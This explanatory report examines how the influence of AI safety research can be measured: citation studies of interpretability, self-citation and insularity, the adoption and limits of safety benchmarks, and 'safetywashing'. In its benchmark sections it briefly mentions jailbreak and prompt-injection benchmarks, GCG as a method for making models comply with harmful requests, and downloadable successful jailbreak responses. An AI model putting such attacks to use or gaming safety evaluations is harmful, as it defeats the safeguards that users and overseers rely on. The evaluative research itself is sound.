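The same error probably affects the 33%. The program classified 488 of the 556 papers correctly. Its precision was 100%, so the 68 errors must all have been interpretability papers that it labeled as outside papers. In the worst case, all 68 were among the 456 highly influenced papers and all proposed new methods. Removing them would lower the share from 33% to about 21%, which would still leave roughly 80 new methods.

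*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) checked a sample of Semantic Scholar's data by hand and found missing references and references assigned to the wrong paper. Papers from large conferences seemed less affected, so these errors probably have little effect on a study of ACL and EMNLP.

### Work that the study left out

For readers interested in safety, the choice of venues is a more serious limit. The study started from two NLP conferences and left out interpretability papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as well as BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpretability. It also left out articles on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and company websites, where researchers have published much of the work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's computations step by step. Survey respondents mentioned some of these articles, but the citation results don't measure their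 influence.

Including the omitted work might have raised interpretability's influence, since it contains some of the best-known safety research. It might also have lowered the typical paper's score by adding many forum posts that few people outside the community read. Papers from 2018 to 2023 mostly studied the transformer models of those years, and the researchers say that their results can't show the influence of today's interpretability work.

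### A less favourable reading in 2026

Marius Mosbach, Mor Geva and their co-authors concluded in a 2024 citation analysis that interpretability had a great impact on NLP. No later study seems to have repeated the analysis, but Mosbach and Geva helped write a position paper that interprets it less favourably. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites the analysis as showing that the impact is "predominantly conceptual", and adds that most citations don't credit interpretability with changes to training, architecture or evaluation.

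The survey supports the first part, since respondents mostly reported new ideas and a better understanding of models. The second part is plausible but goes beyond what the 2024 study measured. Labeling a citation as background doesn't show whether the citing authors changed how they trained a model, and nobody read all the citing papers to check.

Orgad and colleagues also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the workshop's reviewers were looking for this fault.

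The disagreement is partly about what should count. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it informs decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. This test is narrower than influence, because a new idea that only leads to more interpretability research doesn't pass. One of their examples is the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, which they trace to research on *induction heads*, components that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. Anthropic published that research on its own website, so it is not among the papers from two conferences that Mosbach and colleagues started with.

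A follow-up study could test both readings by asking the researchers who wrote the roughly 150 papers proposing new methods which interpretability result they had relied on and what they would have tried without it. They might misremember, but their answers would be more direct evidence of influence than the label used to select the papers.

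## Self-citation and closed research communities

A citation can reflect real use even when it comes from the cited paper's author or a close colleague. An evaluator who wants to know whether research has influenced other people's work therefore needs to know who cites it.

### Four levels of self-citation

Self-citation usually means that authors cite their own earlier work, but larger groups can cite themselves too.

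| Level | What counts as a self-citation | Can a database remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The person under assessment wrote both papers | Yes, in Scopus and Web of Science |
| Co-author | The papers share at least one author, who may be someone else | Yes, in Scopus |
| Organisation | Authors of both papers work at the same company, university or non-profit | Not with a ready-made filter, but a program can use the listed affiliations |
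| Research community | Both papers come from the same community | Only after someone has listed the community's papers |

Scopus lets users exclude citations from one author or from all of a paper's authors. Web of Science removes citations between papers in the set a user has loaded, so loading one researcher's papers removes that researcher's self-citations. Loading a whole community's papers removes citations within the community, but only among papers that Web of Science indexes, and it lacks most arXiv-only work. Google Scholar has no such filter. OpenAlex gives authors and institutions identifiers, so a short program can filter out self-citations by author or institution, but not by community.

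In AI safety, affiliations are a poor guide to whether a citation is independent, because people move between organisations and hold several posts. *What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the best-connected quarter. A reader added that fellowship programmes for new safety researchers borrow mentors from other organisations. If a fellow lists only a university, their later citations of the mentor's work can look independent.

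Typical self-citation rates vary by field. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2012), in *A Small World of Citations?*, counted references to papers that shared an author with the citing paper. These made up about 10% of references in the natural sciences and 20% in the social sciences, and the shares changed little over time.

According to *In health research publications, the number of authors*, papers with more authors receive considerably more citations from their own authors, while the link with citations from other people is weaker. Safety papers can have long author lists. The 200 papers in the co-authorship study had 1,815 different authors, about nine per paper even with each person counted only once. An evaluator comparing a company paper by thirty people with a university paper by two should therefore exclude citations from each paper's own authors.

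### When self-citation is proper

Most researchers work on the same theme over several papers. If a team publishes a test for deceptive behaviour, then a corrected version, then results for newer models, it has to cite the first paper in the other two so that readers know where the test came from. As *Author and Journal Self-Citation in General Surgery Original Research Articles* points out, self-citations, like other references, credit work that the new paper depends on.

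Self-citations are good evidence that a research programme is continuing. They are misleading as evidence of influence on others, and they are easy to manufacture. A researcher with eleven papers cited ten times each has an h-index of 10, and can raise it to 11 by writing one new paper that cites all eleven. Many Italian researchers began citing themselves more after 2011–12, when a national assessment that relied on citations began.

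Removing every self-citation can also mislead, especially if citations from the same organisation count as self-citations. Suppose an AI company's interpretability team publishes a method, and another team there uses it to study training. The second team might well have done something else without the method, so this is real influence. But a citation between colleagues could equally be a courtesy. An evaluator could report three counts: all citations, those from papers with no shared author, and those from other organisations. If the third count is much smaller than the second, the evaluator should read the citations that make up the difference.

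### Measuring how closed a community is

Suppose that a safety community's papers contain 5% of all the references in a field. Other papers cite the community's work 1,000 times in total, and 600 of those citations come from inside the community. If researchers took no account of community when they chose what to cite, about 5% of the citations, or 50, would come from inside. The actual share is 60%:

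observed share ÷ expected share = 60% ÷ 5% = 12

The odds ratio compares the same figures as odds:

odds ratio = (600 ÷ 400) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) = 28.5

In this case, a reference in an inside paper is 28.5 times as likely to point to the community's work as a reference in an outside paper. If the field has 100,000 references, 5,000 are in inside papers, and 600 of those (12%) point to the community's work. The other 95,000 are in outside papers, and 400 of those (0.42%) point to the community's work.

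The ratio, which is 12 here, has a maximum that depends on the community's size. It cannot exceed 20 for a community with 5% of the references, or 5 for one with 20%. The odds ratio has no maximum, so it is better for comparing communities of different sizes.

Neither the ratio nor the odds ratio measures how much the community cites other people's work. In a field of 100,000 references, 12% of the community's references go to its own work. In a field of 15,000, the community would have made only 750 references, and 600 of them (80%) would go to its own work, but the ratio would still be 12 and the odds ratio 28.5. An evaluator therefore has to report separately where a community's citations come from and where its references go.

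### Why closure needs a comparison

Even a healthy specialty could have an odds ratio of 28.5. Machine translation researchers, for example, mostly cite each other because that is where the relevant results are. The interpretability papers that Mosbach and colleagues studied got 37% of their citations from one another, an ordinary share for the conference tracks they compared.

Here is the same community next to two other invented specialties, each of which also supplies 5% of the field's references.

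| | Safety community | Specialty A | Specialty B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations received | 1,000 | 1,400 | 200 |
| Inside citations | 600 (60%) | 910 (65%) | 40 (20%) |
| Outside citations | 400 | 490 | 160 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Odds ratio | 28.5 | 35.3 | 4.8 |

Specialty A is the most closed of the three, but outsiders also cite it the most. Specialty B looks open because it has few citations of any kind. A funder interested in influence on the rest of the field should look at the number of outside citations before the percentages, and then ask whether the safety community is unusually closed for a specialty of its size.

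A group's preference for citing its own papers is hard to interpret without the same figure for other groups. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and divided them into industry-funded papers, papers with other funding, and papers with no funding. The share of references going to industry-funded papers was 2 percentage points higher in industry-funded papers than in papers overall, and the abstract calls industry-funded research increasingly insular. But the other two groups favoured their own papers even more, so industry-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure.

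The result also depends on which papers the evaluator counts as part of the community. A comment on *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a collection of papers about the safety of transformative AI, noted that the list leaned towards large organisations. It included one paper by Dan Hendrycks that had co-authors at DeepMind, but omitted another from the same year that had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. If an evaluator used such a list to define the community, a citation from the omitted paper to the included one would count as coming from outside.

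### Co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers

The most prominent figures on insularity come from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and reported that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

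These figures measure co-authorship, not citation. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, whereas people cite for many reasons and a citation runs in only one direction. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out that the two groups exchange ideas. The study compares safety with ethics, so it can't show whether safety researchers are cut off from the rest of machine learning.

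Their labels came from 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A paper's score was its number of safety matches divided by all its matches, so 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between meant mixed. They scored authors the same way, across all their papers. A language model removed irrelevant papers, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with 109 and 113 of them. But the labels still depended on word choice. "Explainability" was a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one, so two papers on explaining loan decisions to applicants could get opposite labels because they used different terms.

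The safety side is also very broad, because it includes work on the robustness and explainability of narrow or deployed models, which *Whose Safety?* classifies separately from safety. The 83.1% figure may fairly describe people who work on robustness and explainability, but it is weak evidence about the much smaller group who study misalignment.

It is also unclear how the study treated the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. The study reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. If the network has only those two groups, these figures imply about 36 links between the groups and 77 between ethics authors for every 100 between safety authors. Then 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, are within a group, which is exactly the published figure. The match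 suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields.

If the only authors were in safety and ethics, in the proportions the study found, chance alone would put about 51% of links within a group. The observed figure is 83%, which is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly work within their own group. It doesn't show that the divide is unusual, because nobody has calculated the same figure for a pair of fields such as computer vision and language processing.

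The claim about bridging links is weaker. The abstract attributes them to 5% of papers, even in the version published in 2026, but the table of results gives figures for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in any research network have a great many co-authors.

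Another result in the study does not fit well with the idea that safety and ethics researchers form separate communities. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, so there is some separation. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be this close to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics.

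### Citation evidence on safety organisations

No study seems to have measured what share of citations to papers from organisations such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes from inside the safety community. The doctoral students who made the co-authorship map considered using citations but couldn't find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age and thought it was often unclear what a citation meant.

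*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* comes closest to measuring how closed safety research is. A language model read 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers, nearly all in full, and recorded whether each referred to the other field. It found no such reference in 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers, and most of the references it did find were superficial. Safety papers look somewhat less closed on this measure, but a missing reference may not mean a field is closed, since a paper on adversarial images may have no reason to discuss ethics. Humans checked the model's scores for how deeply papers engaged with the other field, and agreement in the first round was only moderate. Like the co-authorship study, this one compares safety with ethics, not with machine learning in general.

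Toner and Acharya's 2022 study grouped papers by their citation links and found eight clusters of safety research (three on robustness, two on interpretability and three on reward learning), plus a separate cluster of less technical writing about AI risk. If all safety research had formed one closed circle, most of it would probably have fallen into one cluster. The result therefore counts against a single circle, at least under a broad definition of safety. It can't show how closed each topic was, because the method groups papers that are closely linked by citations.

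A commenter on the co-authorship map noted that about 5,000 papers in Google Scholar cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out an early technical agenda for the field. The database of safety papers that a LessWrong author presented in March 2026 held close to 4,000. Even if every paper in the database cited *Concrete Problems*, about 1,000 of the citing papers would have come from outside it. The real number is probably much higher, although some of those papers may be safety papers that the database missed. A typical safety paper may have far less reach outside the field.

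Better evidence would not be hard to get. Someone could take every paper that one organisation published over three years, download the papers that cite them, and sort these by whether they share an author, an organisation or only a community with the cited paper. They could do the same for a university group in another specialty for comparison. Deciding who belongs to the community would take most of the work.

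### The charge of insularity and the replies

Celia Ford argues in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the field is too closed. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the donors she discusses.) Researchers post on LessWrong and need the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum. Many of them live and work in the same few places, and much of their money comes from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. Ford says their ideas therefore get too little scrutiny and research gathers around a few topics. She reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. She also quotes critics of research on scheming, who say that a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers.

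In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community's forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that its community-building and its research sustain each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses the concern that such a community could come to think alike, and proposes that researchers share their materials so that outsiders can check their claims. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), insularity was one of the most common themes when people in the field named the movement's mistakes, though there was no consensus.

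The more specific charge that safety research mostly cites itself is still an inference from how the community lives and publishes, because none of this evidence comes from citation counts.

One reader of Transformer objected that most scholars from MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference, but gave no figures. Another thought the critique was a few years out of date, saying that programmes no longer recruit mainly among effective altruists and that the field now includes companies, government institutes, universities and non-profits. This reader also doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison.

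The co-authorship map gives these replies some support. Institutions showed little preference for working with others of their own type, scoring 0.087 on a scale where 0 means that type made no difference and 1 means that they worked only with their own type. More than 95% of the institutions were connected, directly or through others. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers but were much less central to the network than elite universities, so the companies seem more inward-looking than the field as a whole. The students chose the 200 papers by hand, partly from reading lists popular within the community, so the map shows how the best-known work fits together and leaves out most of the rest.

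The strongest reply is that most safety research now comes from outside the community that Ford describes. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 954 safety papers from 2026, of which only 150 had backing from a safety organisation or funder on its list. A citation from one safety paper to another can therefore come from outside the community, but a study that defined the community by topic would count it as internal.

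## Safety benchmarks that later papers adopt

A citation can be a passing mention even when it comes from outside the safety community. Readers can often check whether a paper used a benchmark, because a team that runs one normally reports a score.

A safety benchmark is a set of test cases for AI systems, with a rule for scoring the results. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. AdvBench has 520 requests for harmful behaviour, and a model does well by refusing them. If every team uses the same cases and scoring rule, their results should be comparable.

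Adopting a benchmark seems to be stronger evidence of use than citing it. Adding a reference takes a minute, while running a benchmark takes working code and computing time, and the score becomes part of the later paper's claims. Adoption still isn't the same as influence, since the later paper's team might have run a similar benchmark if this one hadn't existed.

### Mentioning, running and modifying

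Later papers can use a benchmark to different degrees, and their text usually shows which.

| Degree of use | What the later paper does | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Names the benchmark as background | A citation in the introduction or the review of earlier work, with no score |
| Run | Tests models on the published version | The name in the description of the experiments, and a score in the results |
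| Modified run | Uses a subset, a translation or a different scoring program | Words such as "filtered" or "adapted", or a different number of test cases from the original |
| Main result | Rests its central claim on the score | The score in the abstract or the main results table |

A main result can come from a modified version, so an evaluator should record those two separately.

A program can search papers for a benchmark's name and note the section where it appears, but someone has to match different names for the same benchmark. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) shows that counting benchmark use is feasible in research on models trained on data about the Earth's surface. After merging duplicate names, it reports 1,046 evaluations on 401 benchmarks across 152 papers.

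Citations are easier to collect than direct evidence of use, but they can overstate it. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, uses citations as a proxy because there are few direct ways to measure use. It found that most of the yearly citations came from large review papers, which seldom run experiments on the datasets they list.

AdvBench's citation count doesn't show how many papers use the benchmark. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, lists more than 2,600 citations for it. But the paper that introduced AdvBench also introduced GCG, a well-known automated method for making models comply with harmful requests, and many of those citations are probably for GCG. AdvBench is certainly used, though, and *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) calls it the most widely used dataset of malicious instructions.

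Some papers that use the benchmark run only part of it. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), which proposes a defence against such attacks, uses 50 of the 520 requests because many of the others are near-duplicates. Three earlier papers did the same, so the subset has become something of a benchmark itself.

Modifying a benchmark can change the scores. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of an existing safety benchmark, has modernised prompts that are harder on average than the old ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety score fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the prompts were not in English. The results of two papers that both report "AIR-BENCH" scores may therefore not be comparable.

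A new benchmark can also reuse data from an older one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38.2% of them reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. A search for the older benchmark's name would miss teams that ran its questions under a new name.

### The 31 benchmarks that Chu and colleagues tested

Chu and colleagues have made the most detailed study of how researchers receive safety benchmarks. They looked for every benchmark paper that appeared on three topics between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024. They found 13 on hallucination (a model presenting false statements as fact), 12 on jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's refusals) and 6 on prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will process). They compared these with 382 other papers on the same topics, taken from four public reading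 lists that also included all 31 benchmarks.

Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the benchmarks' code on a server with four powerful graphics processors. They gave up on a benchmark if it didn't work after four hours, and when their results differed, the study kept the better one. The testing took more than 220 hours.

| Result | Benchmarks | Share of the 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without modification | 12 | 39% |
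| Ran after repairs | 9 | 29% |
| Had code that never ran | 3 | 10% |
| Had no public code to run | 7 | 23% |

In Chu and colleagues' study, half of the 24 benchmarks with code ran without modification. They write that 61% of the benchmark repositories require modifications, but that figure includes benchmarks with no code and those that never ran. Common faults were incompatible software versions and file paths that didn't exist on the testers' machine. Successful attempts took about two hours on average, and only 16% of the benchmarks had a flawless installation guide.

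The repairs matter for anyone comparing results. Six of the 27 public repositories had problems because OpenAI's software library had changed how programs call its models. One tester rewrote the calls by following OpenAI's guide, and the other wrote code to make the old calls work, so the two working versions were different programs. If later papers don't describe such repairs, a text search will count runs of the modified code as runs of the original.

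The study also found that only 6% of the repositories included any ethical guidance, and that the files of one popular benchmark, JailbreakBench, contained 940 successful jailbreak responses that anyone could download.

### Who gets cited, and for what

Chu and colleagues found no clear difference between the benchmark papers and the others in either citation density or raw citation counts.

Benchmark repositories tended to have more GitHub stars. The study's effect size converts to about a 67% chance that a random benchmark repository has more stars than a random repository from the other papers, with a plausible range of 58% to 77%. But the other papers' repositories averaged about 55 more stars, presumably because a few were extremely popular. The comparison also leaves out papers without public code, which made up 56% of the other papers and 13% of the benchmarks.

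Among the benchmarks, citation density correlated at 0.71 with the highest h-index among the paper's authors. Chu and colleagues do not claim that fame caused the citations, since prominent researchers may also do better work.

The researchers found no significant correlation between citations and measures of code quality, such as how well the code followed programming conventions or how often its authors updated it. But with 27 repositories, an ordinary significance test detects only correlations of about 0.38 or more, and the researchers used a stricter one because they were testing many pairs of measures. A strong correlation is unlikely, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

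Benchmarks with runnable code had a higher citation density than those without accessible code. The difference was significant for code that ran unmodified but not for code that needed repairs, and these two groups did not differ significantly from each other. The study therefore supports publishing working code, but it doesn't show how much a few hours of repairs deter people. The researchers also did not test whether prominent authors were more likely to publish working code.

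These results all measure citations, although the paper describes them as results about adoption. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they use citations as a proxy, because no central record shows which benchmarks researchers run in later work. This matters more for some findings than for others.

Of the correlations with citation counts, the one with the h-index (0.71) is the most likely to change if actual use is counted instead. Suppose 10% of the 300 papers citing a famous laboratory's benchmark run it, and 60% of the 60 papers citing a little-known group's benchmark run it. The famous laboratory's benchmark has five times as many citations, but 30 papers use it and 36 use the other. If fame mostly brings passing mentions, the h-index could correlate much less strongly with use than with citations.

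Working code probably increases a benchmark's use more than its citations, since it makes the benchmark easier to run but hardly affects whether someone can mention it. Citation counts may therefore understate how much the code helps adoption.

The comparison with other papers is harder to interpret because researchers cite papers for different reasons. They may cite a benchmark because they ran it and a paper about an attack as an example of the danger, or the reverse. Researchers may therefore use benchmarks more than other safety work even if the citation densities are equal.

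Reading a sample of the citing papers and sorting them by how much they use the benchmark would settle much of this. Twenty papers for each of the 31 benchmarks, 620 in total, would take about 100 hours at ten minutes each, less than half the time the code testing took.

### How few benchmarks carry most evaluations

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues counted uses of safety datasets directly, in companies' reports on new models rather than in research papers. They collected 144 open datasets, published from 2018 to 2024, for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. They then took the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 model releases, and read what the developers had published about each release.

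Sixteen of the 29 releases reported a numerical safety result, and 13 reported a result on at least one open dataset. The releases used only 14 of the 144 datasets. Eight used TruthfulQA and six used BBQ, a test of social bias. No other dataset appeared in more than three releases, and six appeared in only one. These figures imply between 35 and 38 uses in total, so TruthfulQA and BBQ account for nearly 40% of them.

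The share of datasets in use slightly understates adoption, because some of the 144 datasets came out after the models did. The count also misses tests that the developers kept private, and 11 of the 16 releases with safety results relied at least partly on undisclosed data.

The researchers found less agreement among nine popular benchmark suites, which are collections of tests run together. The suites used 26 safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one suite. TruthfulQA was again the most common, appearing in four. So only a few of the datasets are widely used.

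Solanke finds a similar pattern in a larger set, placing only 7 of 195 safety benchmarks in the "Popular" tier. But a benchmark can enter that tier by having many citations, so the tier doesn't measure use independently of citations. The catalogue also classes 137 of the benchmarks' code repositories as stale.

Researchers usually measure concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every benchmark is used equally and close to 1 if one benchmark gets nearly all the use. The coefficient depends heavily on whether unused benchmarks are included. It is about 0.4 for the 14 datasets in the model releases but above 0.9 for all 144. The study of geospatial models reports 0.51, counting only benchmarks that somebody ran. Its three most popular benchmarks made up only 10.6% of evaluations, so concentration on a few tests isn't inevitable.

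The popularity of benchmarks also changes over time. According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), the number of papers using ImageNet, long the most widely used of the classic image datasets, peaked in 2022, while the use of mathematics and knowledge tests for language models has risen sharply since 2023. Adoption counts therefore need dates, since a benchmark's total over all years may be a poor guide to whether anyone still uses it.

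*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an argument that a dominant benchmark favours methods that happen to suit its quirks, whereas having several lets researchers pick the ones on which their models do best. Either way, the choice of benchmark affects which research looks successful, so it matters whether the popular ones measure safety.

### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models get better safety scores simply by being more capable in general. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such an improvement as progress on safety.

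In the first of three steps, they arranged the scores of *m* models on *b* ordinary capability tests in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. The 12 tests for language models covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. With those weights written as PC₁, the capability score of model *i* is

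capability score of *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single score for each model holds most of the information in the table of results. For the 26 chat models in the study, that score captured 70.8% of the variation.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

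| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks on HarmBench | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |
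| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA follows general capability more closely than a typical capability test follows another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability and the computing power used in training.

TruthfulQA was also the most widely used dataset in the model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined, and they note that developers often present it as a test of capability. Whether scores on BBQ, the second most used, rise with capability depends on which questions a paper reports. Scores on the questions with too little information to answer had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, while scores on those with enough information had a correlation of 76.8%. BBQ included the second kind as a contrast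 to the first, but Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind as having reported it as a safety result.

The "half" depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose, and some of the individual figures are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 81% has a plausible range of about 62% to 91%, so TruthfulQA clearly correlates with capability. The 33% for Discrim-Eval could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 64%, and the true range is probably wider, because this calculation treats the models as independent and models from the same company are not.

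A benchmark can be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods may well be safer, even if it learned to do so by becoming more capable. But when the correlation is high, a better score is poor evidence of progress beyond what larger models would have brought anyway. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

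Testing the same model before and after a safety intervention avoids much of the problem of more capable models scoring higher on safety benchmarks. The Brier score, for example, measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it is nearly useless for ranking them by how well calibrated they are, but it can still be useful for comparing two ways of adjusting one model's confidence. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to same-model comparisons once a benchmark is popular, because it is easier to raise the score with a better model. Someone counting adoption could check this by recording whether each later paper kept the underlying model the same.

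### Evidence since 2024

No later study seems to have repeated the calculation for as wide a range of safety benchmarks. The closest is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

One of the four, R-Judge, tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in records of an agent's actions. Its link with capability depended on the measure used. The F1 score, the benchmark's main measure, had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16. Saying that a whole benchmark "tracks capability" can therefore be too coarse.

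The F1 score had a worse fault. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record and is right π of the time, so

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the proportion of unsafe records (π) is 0.527, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

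The benchmarks also gave different results for which models were safest. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and the worst specificity on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model may score well because it is incompetent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) had already reported low agreement between four such benchmarks on 12 models. Some disagreement is natural because the tests measure different behaviour, but a paper that adopts one of them can't use the score as a general measure of safety.

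After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between safety scores on AgentHarm and those on a separate jailbreak test. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation gives some support to each. The estimate is based on 19 models and has a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. In the same study, the correlation between two benchmarks went from −0.64 to 0.02 as the number of models grew from seven to 18.

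Other recent work also finds a weaker correlation between capability and safety than the one for TruthfulQA. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports only a weak correlation with general ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. These newer benchmarks test what models do more than what they know, and Ren and colleagues had also found low or negative correlations for benchmarks of that kind.

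A benchmark can be independent of capability and still be a poor measure of safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They judged that 81% tested only for risks researchers already understood. In 79%, the only or main measure was the share of cases a model passed or failed. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished more severe harm from less severe harm, and 72 stated which risks they left out.

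Pass rates also don't reflect how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common such requests are in real conversations. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of requests for hateful content and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real chats, requests for sexual content were about 42 times as common as requests for hateful content. The formula therefore gives about 0.00007 for hateful content and 0.009 for sexual content, which is roughly 130 times as high. The paper prints 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't fit its formula. The estimate also leaves out how harmful each failure would be.

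Wide adoption can also make a benchmark less useful over time. The most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish their prompts, so a developer can train a model to refuse exactly those. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cites an assessment that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity". Replacing the prompts, as *AIR-BENCH Live* does, makes the test harder again, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

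## Safety methods that later papers adopt

Papers that run a benchmark usually report a score, but papers that use a method for training or analysing models may mention it in only one sentence. Researchers also alter methods so freely that, after a few years, much of the work that depends on a method is known by another name.

Some papers use a method as published. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to bring models closer to people's preferences about citations. Agreement with people rose by an average of 5.76% across five models. Other papers modify the method. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) lists IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO as variants of DPO. A successor can also replace a method, and newcomers then cite the successor. A method can also become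 so routine that people use it without citing anybody.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Atlas*, tried to trace such lineages automatically through 1.03 million AI papers. They compiled a list of 8,155 methods and their alternative names. A language model then used the text around each reference to assign it one of seven labels: extends, improves, replaces, adapts, uses a component, compares, or background. For every label except background, the model also had to quote a passage from the citing paper about the problem being solved, and a program discarded links whose quotations weren't in the paper.

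The researchers compared their graph with the histories in 30 survey papers. It contained 91.0% of the surveys' methods and had a chain of links for 89.7% of the relations between them, and 92.0% of those chains had the right meaning. So the graph seldom omits a well-known lineage. The test gives little evidence about how many of the 9.4 million links are wrong, or about methods too obscure for a survey. The graph also misses all uncited use, because every link begins with a reference.

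### When nobody cites the origin

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for ideas that become so widely used that people stop citing their source. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) gives the example of Ronald Fisher's 1925 book, which is rarely cited even though it laid the groundwork for many of the statistical methods that scientists use today.

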